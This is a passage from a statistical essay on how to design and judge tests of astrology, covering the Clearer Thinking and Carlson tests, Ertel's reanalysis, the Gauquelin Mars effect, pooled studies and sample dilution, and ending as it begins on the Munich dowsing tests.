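The last column shows how often two people in the group chose the same chart for a question, which would be 20% of the time if they guessed. It includes a few people who did not expect to beat chance. The five self-rated world-class experts agreed most. Their ten pairs agreed in 34 of 120 comparisons over the 12 questions, compared with 24 expected by chance. That may be luck, or they may have learned from similar books. Despite this agreement, they got only 11 of 60 answers right, one fewer than guessers would on average.

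The rule about expecting to beat chance was sensible, because anyone who says after a failure that no astrologer could do this task has to explain why these 152 thought they could. But the rule did not check their expertise, and five people are too few to represent the world's best astrologers, even if they described themselves correctly.

### Subgroups that seem to succeed

Participants also ticked which of 20 types of astrology they had experience with. The 29 who ticked Hellenistic astrology, which follows ancient Greek methods, averaged 2.9 right answers, compared with the 2.4 expected from guessing. A group of guessers would average at least this far from 2.4, in either direction, 3.6% of the time (p = 0.036). On its own, this result would pass the usual 5% threshold.

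With 20 types, though, some type was likely to do well or badly by luck. If the groups were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.036 or lower is 1 − 0.964^20, or about 52%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and here gives 0.72. Greenberg and Ferretti applied it to the one-tailed p-value, which considers only scores above chance, and got 0.356. Neither figure is statistically significant. The correction is somewhat too strict when groups overlap, as these did, but not by enough to change the conclusion. If the Hellenistic astrologers' result were taken as evidence of skill, the average of only 1.6 among the ten people who ticked Egyptian astrology would also need explaining.

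In an analysis done on request after the test, Greenberg and Ferretti could confirm that 17 of the 152 were professionals who, for example, sold readings or had published a book on astrology. These 17 averaged 3.29 right answers (27%, one-tailed p = 0.003). The other 135 averaged about 2.4, as expected from guessing.

This is the best evidence for astrology in the study, and it fits the complaint that amateurs had diluted the result. However, the p-value was calculated as if all 204 answers were independent, although the 17 people judged the same 12 volunteers. Allowing for the agreement usual among astrologers raises it to between 0.01 and 0.05. It is also unclear how many comparisons to correct for. The 20 types, five levels of experience and two grades of professional make 27, and multiplying the original p-value of 0.003 by 27 gives 0.08. The six professionals with the strongest credentials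 also averaged only 2.83, while the other 11 averaged about 3.5, which is the opposite of what one would expect if professional training produced the skill.

Greenberg and Ferretti recommend a new test with only verified professionals and more than 12 volunteers, which is the right response to a promising subgroup. If an organiser names the group in advance, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. A hit rate of 27% would then be well worth knowing, though still far below what the astrologers expected.

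### What astrologers objected to

One criticism of the Clearer Thinking test, made by the astrologer who writes the newsletter See By Starlight in *Why you can't test astrology using blind chart matches, Part II*, is that participants were expected to answer 12 questions in one or two hours, when most astrologers spend that long on a single chart. The objection is stronger than the newsletter makes it, because each question had five charts, which leaves one or two minutes per chart. This is a good reason to give people more time. But McGrew and McFall's astrologers spent roughly half an hour to an hour on each chart and did no better than chance, and Narlikar allowed a month. Lack of time also doesn't explain why more than half of Clearer Thinking's astrologers thought afterwards that they had got more than five of the 12 questions right.

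This matching test can give more than a few sentences about each person. The newsletter's further objection, that matching tests cannot do this, may be true of some other tests.

Another complaint is that the organiser was a sceptic. See By Starlight's *In which a skeptic accidentally proves astrology while trying to disprove it* points out that Greenberg's first call for participants told astrologers to message him for details, whereas a proper study would state its hypothesis, methods and sponsors openly. This criticism of the call is fair, but a sceptical organiser cannot easily make people choose the wrong chart in an online test with fixed answers, and Greenberg and Ferretti released their anonymised data for others to check. An organiser's reputation can still affect who volunteers, and recruiting jointly with an astrological society would address this better than assurances of fairness.

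Greenberg and Ferretti concede that participants rated their own expertise and may have rated it wrongly. The results for the 17 verified professionals partly address this concern. This group did better than the rest, which gives the concern some support, but the result is too fragile to show that they had any skill.

The objection that the leading astrologers stayed away is harder to answer. Greenberg and Ferretti do not say how many of the dozens they invited took part, and most of the organisations that Narlikar invited never replied. A test of volunteers cannot show how the absentees would have scored. But leading astrologers who organise a boycott are partly responsible for their own absence, and that absence is not evidence that they would have passed.

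Organisers can sometimes test the leaders' rules instead. The president of the Maharashtra Astrological Society, which had called for the boycott, gave Narlikar one rule for telling a person's sex from a chart and another for telling intelligence, and claimed that each was right 60% of the time. On the 200 charts, the rule for sex was right 47% of the time and the rule for intelligence 50%. A rule that is right 60% of the time would score 50% or lower in only about one in 400 such tests.

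Astrology's supporters had questioned whether astrology or the astrologers had failed in Pune, so Rajopadhye and Ghatpande (2022), in *Indian Astrology*, programmed a computer to check 16 principles from astrological books against the charts of 338 intelligent and 338 mentally handicapped people. One principle is that a planet in the sixth, eighth or twelfth house harms whatever that planet governs. Mercury is supposed to govern intelligence, so it should be in those houses more often in the handicapped group's charts. It was not, and none of the other principles distinguished the groups either. Rajopadhye and Ghatpande also counted each planet's bad signs in a chart, and the two groups had about the same average.

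Applying the rules by computer avoids the argument about qualifications, because the result doesn't depend on an astrologer's competence. An astrologer can still reply that the skill lies in weighing the rules against each other, which the program did not attempt. But an astrologer who says this gives up the claim that the rules work individually, and would have to take a test to support the claim of skill in weighing them.

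*Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology* objects to counting the Pune test against Western astrologers because they do not claim to diagnose mental handicap. The objection is correct, but the test still counts against Indian astrologers who say they can see intelligence in a chart.

### When failure is the only evidence of incompetence

A driving examiner can reasonably infer that someone who fails the test is unqualified, because many other people pass it, which shows that the skill exists and that the test can detect it. Nobody passed the Pune test, so a critic who infers from the scores that the astrologers were incompetent is assuming that competent astrologers would have passed, which is what the test was meant to determine.

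Removing the people who failed also guarantees a good result. If we exclude everyone in the Pune test who scored below 24 out of 40, one astrologer remains, with a success rate of 60%. The same procedure would work if 27 people judged the charts by tossing coins. The best of them would usually score about 26, and we could dismiss the other 26 people as unqualified. No possible set of scores would then count against the claim that qualified people can read charts by tossing coins.

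A critic can avoid this by naming a standard that anyone could check without seeing the scores, such as ten years of paid practice. A standard named only after the test is a good reason to run a new test with people who meet it, though the organisers may find that some of the original participants already did. If a critic rejects every proposed standard, including nomination by astrologers' own societies, clients have no way of finding a genuine astrologer either.

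### Recording who refused and who dropped out

A test's average includes only the people who sent in answers, so readers need to know how many others could have done so. The Pune organisers reported this better than most organisers do.

| Stage | Pune, individuals | Pune, organisations | Clearer Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | Open call | About 12 | Open call, and dozens by name |
| Showed interest | About 150 | 2 | Not reported |
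| Asked for the material | 51 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sent in answers | 27 | 1 | 328 |
| Counted as practitioners | 27 | 1 | 152 |

Dropouts can in principle change a test's result a great deal. If the 24 astrologers who dropped out of the Pune test had all scored 28, the average for all 51 would have been 22.3 instead of 17.25, well above chance. But that would require all the skilled astrologers to have dropped out and the unskilled ones to have stayed in. Participants had to decide whether to send in their answers before seeing their scores, so low scores could not have made them drop out. They may have dropped out because they lacked confidence, but in other tests confident astrologers have been no more accurate than hesitant ones. A boycott is more worrying, because it could keep out a whole school or society whose members share the same training.

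The following protocol would deal with most of these problems:

1. Ask at least two professional bodies to nominate practitioners, and invite each nominee by name. Run an open call as well, and report the two groups separately.
2. Agree with the bodies on a qualification check that uses only facts available before the test, such as a diploma or years of paid work. Have somebody who will not see the scores verify them.
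3. Show every applicant the task and a worked example. Ask how many answers they expect to get right, and admit to the main analysis only those who expect to beat chance.
4. Pay participants for their time, whatever they score, and let them choose a deadline that they consider adequate.
5. Give each person a number on first contact. Record the date of every invitation, reply, refusal and withdrawal, with the person's reason if they will give one.
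6. Before scoring anything, publish the number of people at each stage and the list of subgroups to be analysed. Ask the nominating bodies to confirm in writing that the people who finished are acceptable representatives.
7. Require an answer to every question. Count a person who returns nothing as a dropout, and report how the result would change under different assumptions about what the dropouts would have scored.
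8. Keep everyone who passed the check in the analysis, including anybody whom a critic later calls incompetent. If the critic proposes a better check, use it for the next test.

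## Setting the pass mark and fixing the analysis in advance

After agreeing on who will take part in a test, both sides still have to agree on what score counts as a pass and how to calculate it. If they leave this until the answers are in, each side can choose the analysis that suits it. In the most famous test of astrologers, which *Nature* published in 1985, Carlson fixed the main rules beforehand. People still argue about the result, partly because the plan left a few choices open.

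### The cost of a strict pass mark

Clearer Thinking's prize for at least 11 right answers out of 12 shows what a strict mark costs. The chance that someone guessing among five charts gets 11 or 12 right is

12 × (1/5)^11 × (4/5) + (1/5)^12 = 0.0000002,

or about 2 in 10 million. Swapping 1/5 and 4/5 in the formula gives the chance for an astrologer who is right 80% of the time. Such a person would have an astonishing ability, but would win only 27% of the time.

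Organisers have a reason to be strict with a prize, because many guessers may try for it. Up to 200 people were eligible for this one, which gives the following figures:

| Pass mark (out of 12) | One guesser passes | At least one of 200 guessers passes | Someone who is right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06% | 11% | 93% |
| 9 | 0.006% | 1.2% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.09% | 56% |
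| 11 | 0.00002% | 0.004% | 27% |

A mark of 9 would have been a better compromise. It would have nearly tripled the chance of finding a real talent, with about a 1 in 80 risk of paying a lucky guesser. The choice of mark made no difference, since nobody got more than five right.

Asking more questions can lower both kinds of error. Suppose the organisers want a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 and at least 90% power. For a claimed hit rate of 80%, 12 questions with a pass mark of 8 are enough. A claim of 50% needs about 45 questions, a claim of 30% about 350, and a claim of 25% about 1,300. The number rises quickly because halving the gap between the claim and the chance rate roughly quadruples the questions needed. The claimant therefore has to state a hit rate before the organisers can decide how many questions to ask.

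### Carlson's test

Carlson got the hit rate from three advisers, all members of the National Council for Geocosmic Research, an astrologers' research organisation. They listed about 90 astrologers who had some background in psychology and the respect of their peers. The advisers thought a random sample from the list would be right at least half the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Carlson invited everyone on the list, and 28 astrologers accepted, including two who had heard about the test and asked to join.

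The task used the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire with 480 true-or-false items that scores people on 18 scales, such as dominance. The advisers chose it because its traits seemed closest to those astrologers see in a chart. For each volunteer's natal chart, the astrologer received three personality profiles, one from the chart's owner and two from other volunteers chosen at random. The astrologer picked a first and a second choice and rated how well each profile fitted the chart, from 1 to 10. Volunteers had to document their time of birth to within 15 minutes, and a mother's memory was not accepted as evidence.

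Carlson worked out the number of charts from the prediction. He wanted half of *n* charts to be four standard deviations above a third of *n*, so

*n*/2 = *n*/3 + 4 × √(*n* × 1/3 × 2/3),

which gives *n* = 128. He sent out 224 charts but got only 116 back. Some astrologers withdrew when they saw how much work it was, and one would continue only in exchange for free access to the raw data.

Carlson required a score at least 2.5 standard deviations above chance to count as support for astrology. He also fixed a score that would count against it, at least 2.5 standard deviations below the advisers' prediction. Organisers often forget this second threshold. With 116 charts, 52 or more right would support the claim, 44 or fewer would count against it, and 45 to 51 would be inconclusive. The next table shows how often each verdict would occur.

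| True hit rate | Supports the claim (52 or more) | No conclusion (45 to 51) | Counts against it (44 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (guessing) | 0.7% | 12% | 87% |
| 40% | 17% | 47% | 36% |
| 50% (as predicted) | 89% | 11% | 0.6% |

These rules were fair to both sides if the true hit rate was 33% or 50%. For astrologers with a hit rate of 40%, the result would usually have been inconclusive or unfavourable, but nobody had claimed that rate.

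The astrologers' first choice was right for 40 of the 116 charts, or 34%. This is almost exactly what guessing would produce, and 3.3 standard deviations below the predicted 58 charts. Their first choices were no more likely to be right when they rated the fit highly. The charts belonged to different people, so the result does not depend on a few unusual charts, unlike the result of Vernon Clark's test.

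Carlson's experiment refuted the advisers' prediction, which was the claim under test. The first choices alone do not support his broader conclusion that it "clearly refutes the astrological hypothesis", because the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 26% to 43%, which is consistent with a modest ability.

### Why Carlson set half the study aside

In the other half of the study, the astrologers wrote readings of the volunteers' charts, and each volunteer tried to pick their own from three. Of the 83 volunteers, 28 (34%) succeeded. Carlson also gave the same sets of readings to a control group, matching each control subject to a volunteer with the same sun sign. None of the three readings was the control subject's own. He used this group to check whether an appealing phrase or the sun sign could explain any success by the volunteers, in which case both groups would pick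 the volunteers' readings equally often. The control group picked them more often, in 42 of 94 cases (45%), and Carlson attributed this to luck.

Carlson did not count this result as a second failure for astrology, a decision that favoured astrology. He had also asked people to pick their own personality profile from three, and this positive control failed. Of 56 volunteers, 25 (45%) chose correctly, but control subjects who had only other people's profiles to choose from scored about as well (21 of 50, or 42%). Because the volunteers had shown no sign of recognising an accurate description of themselves, their failure to recognise the astrologers' readings could not count against the astrologers.

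Another decision was reasonable but unplanned. The volunteers had also ranked and rated each section of the readings separately, such as the one on relationships. When Carlson opened the first envelopes, he saw that people who ranked one section of a reading first usually ranked its other sections first too. He could not tell whether they had judged the sections independently, so he rejected these data. A trial run with ten people would probably have revealed the problem before the real test.

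### Ertel's reanalysis

In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009), the psychologist Suitbert Ertel reanalysed Carlson's published figures. The astrologers had ranked the right profile first 40 times and second 46 times, so it was in their top two in 86 of 116 cases. Guessing would put it there 77.3 times on average, and would do at least as well as the astrologers 5.4% of the time (p = 0.054). Ertel also combined all the ratings, which he read off Carlson's graphs, and found that profiles with higher ratings were slightly more likely to be the right ones (p = 0.037). He concluded that this evidence is too weak to verify astrology but strong enough to make Carlson's verdict untenable.

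Carlson wrote that he had decided, before analysing the data, to compare first and second choices, so the idea was not Ertel's. Ertel's accusation that he then ignored this plan is not quite right. Carlson counted how often the correct profile came third, which also shows how often it came first or second. It came third 28 times out of 114, two standard deviations less often than expected by chance, and he dismissed this result because it fell short of 2.5 standard deviations.

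However, the advisers had made no prediction about second choices, and the plan evidently did not say what to do with incomplete answers. For two charts the astrologer gave only a first choice, which was wrong. Ertel counted both as misses. If he had left them out, the p-value would have been about 0.03, so he was being strict with astrology here. The same answers allow several reasonable analyses:

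| Analysis | Planned in advance? | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First choice only | Yes, with an agreed prediction | 0.43 |
| First or second choice, counting the two incomplete answers as misses | Yes, but with no prediction | 0.054 |
| First or second choice, leaving out the incomplete answers | Not in this detail | 0.03 |
| Average place of the right profile (first, second or third) | No | 0.08 |
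| All ratings combined | No, Carlson had planned to analyse each choice separately | 0.037 |

None of these reaches Carlson's threshold, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. Ertel objects that psychologists normally accept 0.05. That would have been a fair argument before the test, but it is a weak reason to change the threshold now. Even with a threshold of 0.05, one of Ertel's two results would narrowly fail.

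The same astrologers ranked and rated the same profiles at one sitting, so their choices and ratings are closer to one result counted twice than to two methods that replicate each other, as Ertel treats them. Oddly, the astrologers also put the right profile second more often than first, whereas people with some skill should do the opposite. In Ertel's table, 37% of the profiles rated 4 to 8 were the right ones, but only 5 of the 19 with the top ratings of 9 or 10 were. Some ratings were missing, and the raw data are no longer available.

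Ertel says that Carlson should have offered two profiles instead of three. That might have made the choice easier, but the advisers had approved three and made their prediction accordingly. His criticism of the decoys is stronger. Random decoys can closely resemble the right profile, and the astrologer Teresa Hamilton gave up for this reason. Organisers could avoid this problem by choosing decoys that differ from the right profile by some minimum amount. Hamilton also said that Carlson had followed none of her suggestions, which contradicts his statement that he adopted every reasonable suggestion from the advising astrologers.

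Carlson also withheld the volunteers' sex because he feared that an astrologer could use it to rule out profiles. But the inventory scores men and women by different norms, and a psychologist would want to know which applied. Carlson could have dealt with both concerns by using three people of the same sex and saying which it was.

Ertel is right that 116 charts are too few to detect a small effect. If astrologers really can put the right profile in the first two places 74% of the time, as they did here, a new test with the same threshold would need about 550 charts to have a 90% chance of detecting it. The pass mark would be 395 charts. Before the test, the two sides would have to agree that only this result counts and how to treat incomplete answers. They could still report the ratings, but only as a source of ideas for the next test.

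### Who counts as a champion

The plan must also specify which cases to include. Michel Gauquelin divided the daily path of Mars across the sky into 12 sectors. He reported that sports champions were born unusually often when Mars was in one of two sectors, just after rising or just after its highest point. The critics Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu (1997), in *Is the "Mars Effect" Genuine?*, put the chance rate for these two sectors at about 17.2%. Of Gauquelin's 2,088 well-known champions, 452 (21.6%) were born with Mars in one of them. That is more than five standard deviations above chance, so luck is a very poor explanation.

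Sceptics first suspected that Gauquelin's chance rate was too low, because births are more common in the early morning and perhaps 22% of all people were born in these sectors. The statistician Marvin Zelen proposed a check, and Gauquelin and his wife Françoise collected data on 16,756 ordinary people born at about the same times and places as 303 of the champions. Only 17% were born in the two sectors, so Gauquelin was right about the chance rate.

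Zelen and his colleagues then examined the 303 champions themselves and noted that about half of their excess came from Paris. Kurtz and colleagues defend this scrutiny because Zelen had proposed a random sample and Gauquelin had not drawn the 303 at random. The question was fair, but the sceptics asked it after seeing a result they had not expected, so it could only justify another test.

The remaining issue was the choice of champions. A Belgian committee of sceptics had tested 535 champions in the 1960s and 1970s and found that 22% were born in the two sectors, but Gauquelin had helped to supply the data. The committee included Belgian footballers only if they had played for their country at least 20 times. Of the footballers who met this cut-off, 21% were born in the two sectors, compared with 12% of those who did not. Nobody knows how the committee chose 20, or whether anyone involved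 had already looked at the footballers' Mars positions.

An American group then requested birth data for every eligible athlete in five sports directories, wherever the state would supply them. Of 408 champions, 55 (13.5%) were born with Mars in the two sectors. Gauquelin replied that many of them were not famous enough. He kept 192 in his files and discarded 216, already knowing where Mars had been at each birth.

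In 1986, Ertel searched Gauquelin's archive with his permission and found 1,503 champions whom Gauquelin had never published. Of these, 14.8% were born with Mars in the two sectors, compared with 21.75% of the 2,888 he had published. Gauquelin had evidently judged athletes more generously when Mars was in those sectors, whether or not he realised it.

This explains much of the effect, but not all of it. Of the 4,391 published and unpublished champions, about 850, or 19.4%, were born with Mars in one of the two sectors, which is still nearly four standard deviations above 17.2%. Kurtz and colleagues think that Gauquelin also discarded birth records he considered unreliable, and did so more readily when Mars was outside those sectors. They point to 165 champions whom he kept even though their records were hard to trace, 31% of whom were born with Mars in one of the sectors. This is plausible,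 although they too chose their group after seeing the data.

A French committee made the best attempt to settle the matter. It published its protocol in 1982, before collecting the data, and Gauquelin agreed to the test. Of 1,120 French champions, 207 (18.5%) were born with Mars in the two sectors, and the committee's shuffled data suggested a chance rate of about 18%. If the true rate had been 22%, the expected count would have been about 246, and a result as low as 207 would have been very unlikely. The test was too small to rule out a true rate of 19.4%. Gauquelin proposed changes to the committee's list, most of which would have raised the percentage. In the American and French tests combined, where people other than Gauquelin chose the champions, the figure was 17.1%.

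Ertel defended the effect differently. He argued that if it exists only in great athletes, it should grow with fame, which he measured by counting the reference books that mention a person. In *Update on the "Mars Effect"* (1992), he applied this test to the 408 American champions, using slightly wider sectors, for which the chance rate is 22.2%. The share born with Mars in these sectors rose from 18.1% among champions with no mentions to 21.5% among those with one and 25.9% among those with two or more (p = 0.06).

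Counting mentions is more objective than asking Gauquelin who was famous. But Kurtz and colleagues object that the idea came from Gauquelin's attempt to explain away the American result, so the same data cannot also confirm it. They add that Ertel left out the five directories the Americans had taken names from. When they corrected his counts for 933 of the French champions, they found no steady trend. Ertel himself reports that for some professions and planets, such as scientists and Saturn, the effect shrinks with fame. If a rise and a fall can both count as planetary effects, almost any clear trend can be counted as a success.

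The proposal at the end of Ertel's article is much better. He invited sceptics to help collect 200 eminent female champions and 200 eminent male musicians. He predicted that births in the Mars sectors would be unusually common among the champions and unusually rare among the musicians, and said that finding no difference between the two groups would disconfirm the Mars effect. The sceptics would help set the criteria for eminence. For such a test to work, the people applying these criteria would have to finish their list before anybody looked up a time of birth.

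### Pooling the tests

Reviewers can also make up for small tests by combining their results. Dean and Kelly pooled more than 40 studies in which nearly 700 astrologers matched about 1,150 charts with information about people. They expressed each result as an effect size, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.051, equivalent to being right about 52.5% of the time in a choice between two. The standard deviation was 0.118, and they give a p-value of 0.66.

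The p-value is misleading. It seems to come from dividing the average by the standard deviation, which measures how much single studies vary. An average of 40 studies varies much less, typically by 0.118 ÷ √40 = 0.019. The reported average is 2.7 times that, and chance alone would produce an average that far from zero less than once in 100 attempts. The pooled studies therefore don't show that astrologers perform at chance.

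Dean and Kelly offer another explanation, publication bias. Researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure, and when Dean and Kelly plotted the studies, negative results seemed to be missing. Adding about 40 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero and a similar spread would make the overall average compatible with chance. If the missing studies averaged −0.05, nine would be enough. That many could quite plausibly exist, since a small matching test is easy to run and easy to forget if the result disappoints. But nobody has counted them, so the pooled average leaves open whether astrologers have a very slight ability.

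The published average is much stronger evidence against what astrologers usually claim than against a small effect. Dean and Kelly estimate that the accuracy astrologers report corresponds to an effect size of at least 0.5, about ten times the average they found in published studies. Any failed tests that went unpublished can only have made that average too high.

The defence of astrology *Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology* objects that the pooled figure includes poor studies and uses the wrong effect size for Carlson's test, 0.017 instead of Ertel's 0.15. Using Ertel's figure would raise the average of the 40 studies by only about 0.003 if they were weighted equally, or about 0.013 if they were weighted by number of charts. Excluding poor studies is a good idea if someone who has not seen the results chooses which to exclude.

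### A favourable review and the argument over it

*How to Think About the Astrology Research Program* (McRitchie, 2022) is much more favourable to astrology. It relies on ten studies that the astrologer Robert Currey had collected from 2020 and 2021. All ten are statistically significant, and their average effect size is 0.24.

The most impressive test matched charts to biographies. The mathematician Vincent Godbout replaced the astrologers with a computer program, which compared keywords from the biographies of 73 famous people with about 3,000 keywords that 25 astrological authors associate with chart features. A person picked the biographical keywords without seeing the charts. For each subject, the program ranked all 73 possible matches. The correct match ranked in the top seven for 24 subjects, when chance would put it there for about seven (p = 0.00000004).

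Luck is not a plausible explanation for this result, but age could explain it without astrology. A chart shows roughly how old its owner is, and biographies of people from the same generation may share certain words. If the keywords for a slow planet such as Neptune happened to suit one generation, the program would do well with many people at once. Ranking each person only against others born in the same year would show whether this matters.

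The program also has many settings. McRitchie reports that its results got worse when Godbout used the Indian zodiac or changed how close two planets must be to an exact angle for the angle to count, and takes this as a sign that the usual Western settings are right. But a researcher who had tried several settings and kept the best would also get worse results with the others. Without a dated plan, readers can't tell whether the settings were chosen that way.

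Some other studies have the same problem. Alexander Boxer found no link between sun signs and becoming a justice of the US Supreme Court. Currey then looked at the charts of 115 justices for various combinations of Venus and Jupiter, the planets that astrologers associate with judges, and found an effect size of 0.31. The choice of planets follows the textbooks, but a combination can be defined in several ways, and Currey chose the definition after the simpler test had failed. Another study reports a sample size of 5,200, but this counts each of 1,300 couples four times.

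Dean and Kelly replied in the same journal, and McRitchie (2023) answers their criticisms. One criticism was that the ten studies included no negative results. McRitchie says none were published in those two years, but the 2022 essay itself cites a 2020 sun-sign study in a list of studies of which "many" had led to disappointing results. A complete absence of negative results would also be suspicious. Even if all ten hypotheses were true and each study had 80% power, all ten would succeed only about 11% of the time. More likely, researchers did not publish their failures, or they adjusted the analysis until it worked.

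Dean and Kelly also argued that people's knowledge of astrology could have produced the correlations, as it apparently did in the early studies of sun signs and extraversion. McRitchie answers with Currey's reanalysis of Dean's own data on extraversion and neuroticism. Currey found links with the moon and the ascendant as well as the sun sign, and few people know their moon or ascendant sign. This is a good answer if the links are real, but Currey found them in data that Dean had already reported as a failure.

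McRitchie recommends such reanalysis and calls it "pro-replication". It can correct mistakes, and Ertel's paper drew attention to a comparison that Carlson had discussed only briefly. But if people re-examine only the negative studies, they will find only the mistakes that hurt astrology, and the literature will become biased in its favour.

Both sides agree that independent researchers should repeat the positive studies, and Godbout's would be among the easiest to repeat. Godbout could fix every setting in the program and give it, along with its keywords, to someone both sides trust. A sceptic and an astrologer could then choose a new set of biographies together and publish the pass mark and the rule for ranking people by birth year. If they also registered the test publicly before running it, anyone could later ask for the result, even if it was a failure that neither would otherwise have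 published.

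## What impostors in the sample do to the result

Carlson based his pass mark on a prediction about the average astrologer on his advisers' list. Impostors on such a list would lower the average by a calculable amount, so a defender who blames them for a failed test should say how many there must have been.

### The dilution formula

Suppose a share *g* of the participants are skilled and have a hit rate of *p*₁, while the rest guess and have a hit rate of *p*₀. If everyone answers the same number of questions, the group's expected hit rate is

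*g* × *p*₁ + (1 − *g*) × *p*₀ = *p*₀ + *g*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If the impostors only guess, the group's lead over chance is the skilled people's lead multiplied by *g*, the fraction of the group with the skill. In Carlson's task a guesser is right a third of the time, and the advisers expected astrologers to be right half the time, a lead of 16.7 percentage points. If only one astrologer in ten has the skill, the group's lead is 1.7 points.

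So small a lead is hard to distinguish from luck. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, so detecting a tenth of it takes about 100 times as many. In general the number needed grows as 1/*g*². For a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, it is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*g*(*p*₁ − *p*₀))]²,

where *p* is the group's diluted hit rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 80%. Carlson's task gives these figures:

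| Share of participants with the skill | Group's expected hit rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | about 50 |
| 50% | 41.7% | about 200 |
| 25% | 37.5% | about 800 |
| 10% | 35% | about 5,000 |
| 1% | 33.5% | about 500,000 |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they are not if many people judge the same few charts. It also assumes that the sample contains skilled people in the stated proportion, but a small sample may contain none. If one astrologer in ten is skilled, a group of six picked at random has no skilled member 53% of the time, and asking that group more questions will not help.

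### How many skilled astrologers two tests allow

The formula also works backwards. Given a group's hit rate, the share of skilled people is

*g* = (group's hit rate − *p*₀) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Carlson's astrologers got 40 of 116 matches right, or 34.5%, so the best estimate for *g* is 7%. But the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate extends to 43.1%, which puts the upper limit for *g* at (43.1 − 33.3) ÷ (50 − 33.3) = 0.59. Nearly 60% of the matches could therefore have come from people who are right half the time. This is a share of the matches, not of the astrologers, because, as Ertel points out, Carlson did not say how many astrologers finished, and one took more charts than the others.

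Carlson therefore refuted the advisers' prediction for their list as a whole, but not the weaker claim that half the people on it could do the task. Anyone who defends the weaker claim instead has to accept that impostors made at least four in ten of the matches, even though the advisers had listed only astrologers whom their peers respected.

The 2024 test of 152 astrologers is more informative. A guesser averages 2.4 right out of 12, and someone who is right half the time averages 6. Greenberg and Ferretti report an average of 2.49, with an upper confidence limit of 2.70, so *g*, the share of astrologers who are right half the time, is at most (2.70 − 2.4) ÷ (6 − 2.4) = 0.083, or about 12 of the 152. If we allow for the slight agreement among the astrologers, who all judged the same volunteers, the upper limit on the average rises to about 3.0 and the limit on *g* to about 17%.

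The individual scores give a tighter bound, because nobody got more than five right. Someone who is right half the time scores five or less with probability 1,586 ÷ 4,096 = 0.387. If there were three such people among the 152, the chance that all three would score five or less is 0.387³, or 5.8%. With four, it is 2.2%. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is therefore compatible with only about three such people.

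This calculation ignores the guessers, about three of whom should also have scored above 5 by luck. The chance that none of 152 guessers would do so is only 5%, so the top scores were a little low even for people with no skill. The scores also varied slightly less than guessers' scores would, with a standard deviation of 1.30 compared with 1.39. If 8% of the group had been right half the time, the standard deviation would have been about 1.7.

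Both bounds depend on how good the skilled people are supposed to be:

| Hit rate of the skilled astrologers | Most that the average allows | Most that the lack of scores above 5 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38 | 23 |
| 40% | 19 | 7 |
| 50% | 12 | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | 0 |

If genuine astrologers are right half the time, impostors can explain this result only if they made up about 149 of the 152 people in the sample. If the group is typical of astrologers, a client who picked one at random would have about a 2% chance of finding a genuine one. The test provides much less evidence about weak skill. The 17 verified professionals averaged 27%, which is comfortably within both bounds.

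### Screening and retesting

If genuine practitioners are rare, it makes more sense to look for them individually. Suppose 1,000 people say they can do something and 1% of them are right. The organisers give everyone a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, retest those who pass, and then test those who pass both rounds a third time.

| | Skilled people left | Guessers left | Share who are skilled |
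|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After two tests | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After three tests | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

Each pass multiplies the odds by 16, as in the earlier calculation for a single claim. By the end of repeated testing, however, half the skilled people have failed at least one test, so organisers who want to keep them should use longer tests.

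The last column assumes that ten of the 1,000 were skilled. If none were, the chance that at least one guesser would pass all three tests is about 12%. A fourth test would reduce that chance to 0.6%. Organisers who doubt that the skill exists should therefore plan four tests.

The retest has to use new charts. Someone who did well on 12 charts, through luck or a rule that happened to suit those charts, can do well again by repeating the same answers, even if the organisers never reveal which were right. The results of the 17 professionals show how this might happen. Greenberg and Ferretti report that eight of them (47%) got each of three questions right, which accounts for 24 of their 56 right answers. On the other nine questions they were right 21% of the time, which is almost exactly chance. This does not prove that the professionals were guessing, because setting aside the best three questions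 after the event always makes the rest look worse. But if the volunteers in those three questions happened to fit a common stereotype of their signs, a retest would repeat the accident unless it used new volunteers.

The scores that got people into the retest must also stay out of the final result. If 1,000 people guessed every answer on the 2024 test, the top scorer would usually get seven or eight out of 12 right, which looks like a hit rate of about 60%. The same person would average 2.4 out of 12 on new questions.

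A swindler can produce such a winner on purpose. A stock tipster writes to 6,400 people, telling half that a certain share will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, the tipster writes only to those who received the correct forecast and splits them the same way. After six weeks, 100 people have received six correct forecasts in a row, which a guesser has only a 1 in 64 chance of achieving. The tipster then offers to sell them a seventh forecast.

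Those 100 people are reasoning reasonably from what they have seen, but they cannot see the 6,300 letters that went wrong. They could protect themselves by ignoring the record so far and asking for six new forecasts before paying. The tipster would then fool only one or two of the 100. Someone who tests 1,000 honest guessers and announces the winner has done much the same as the tipster, without meaning to deceive anybody.

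### The Munich dowsing tests

In 1986 the West German government gave physicists in Munich 400,000 marks to test whether dowsers can find water. According to Norton (2020), in *Dowsing*, the project involved some 500 dowsers and 10,000 individual tests.

The best-known part took place in a barn, with 43 dowsers and 843 double-blind trials. As McGill Office for Science and Society's *Dowsing* explains, the experimenters put a short water pipe on a wagon that could move along a ten-metre line on the ground floor. A computer chose a random position for each trial. The dowser walked along the same line on the floor above and said where the pipe was. The researcher standing nearby did not know the pipe's position.

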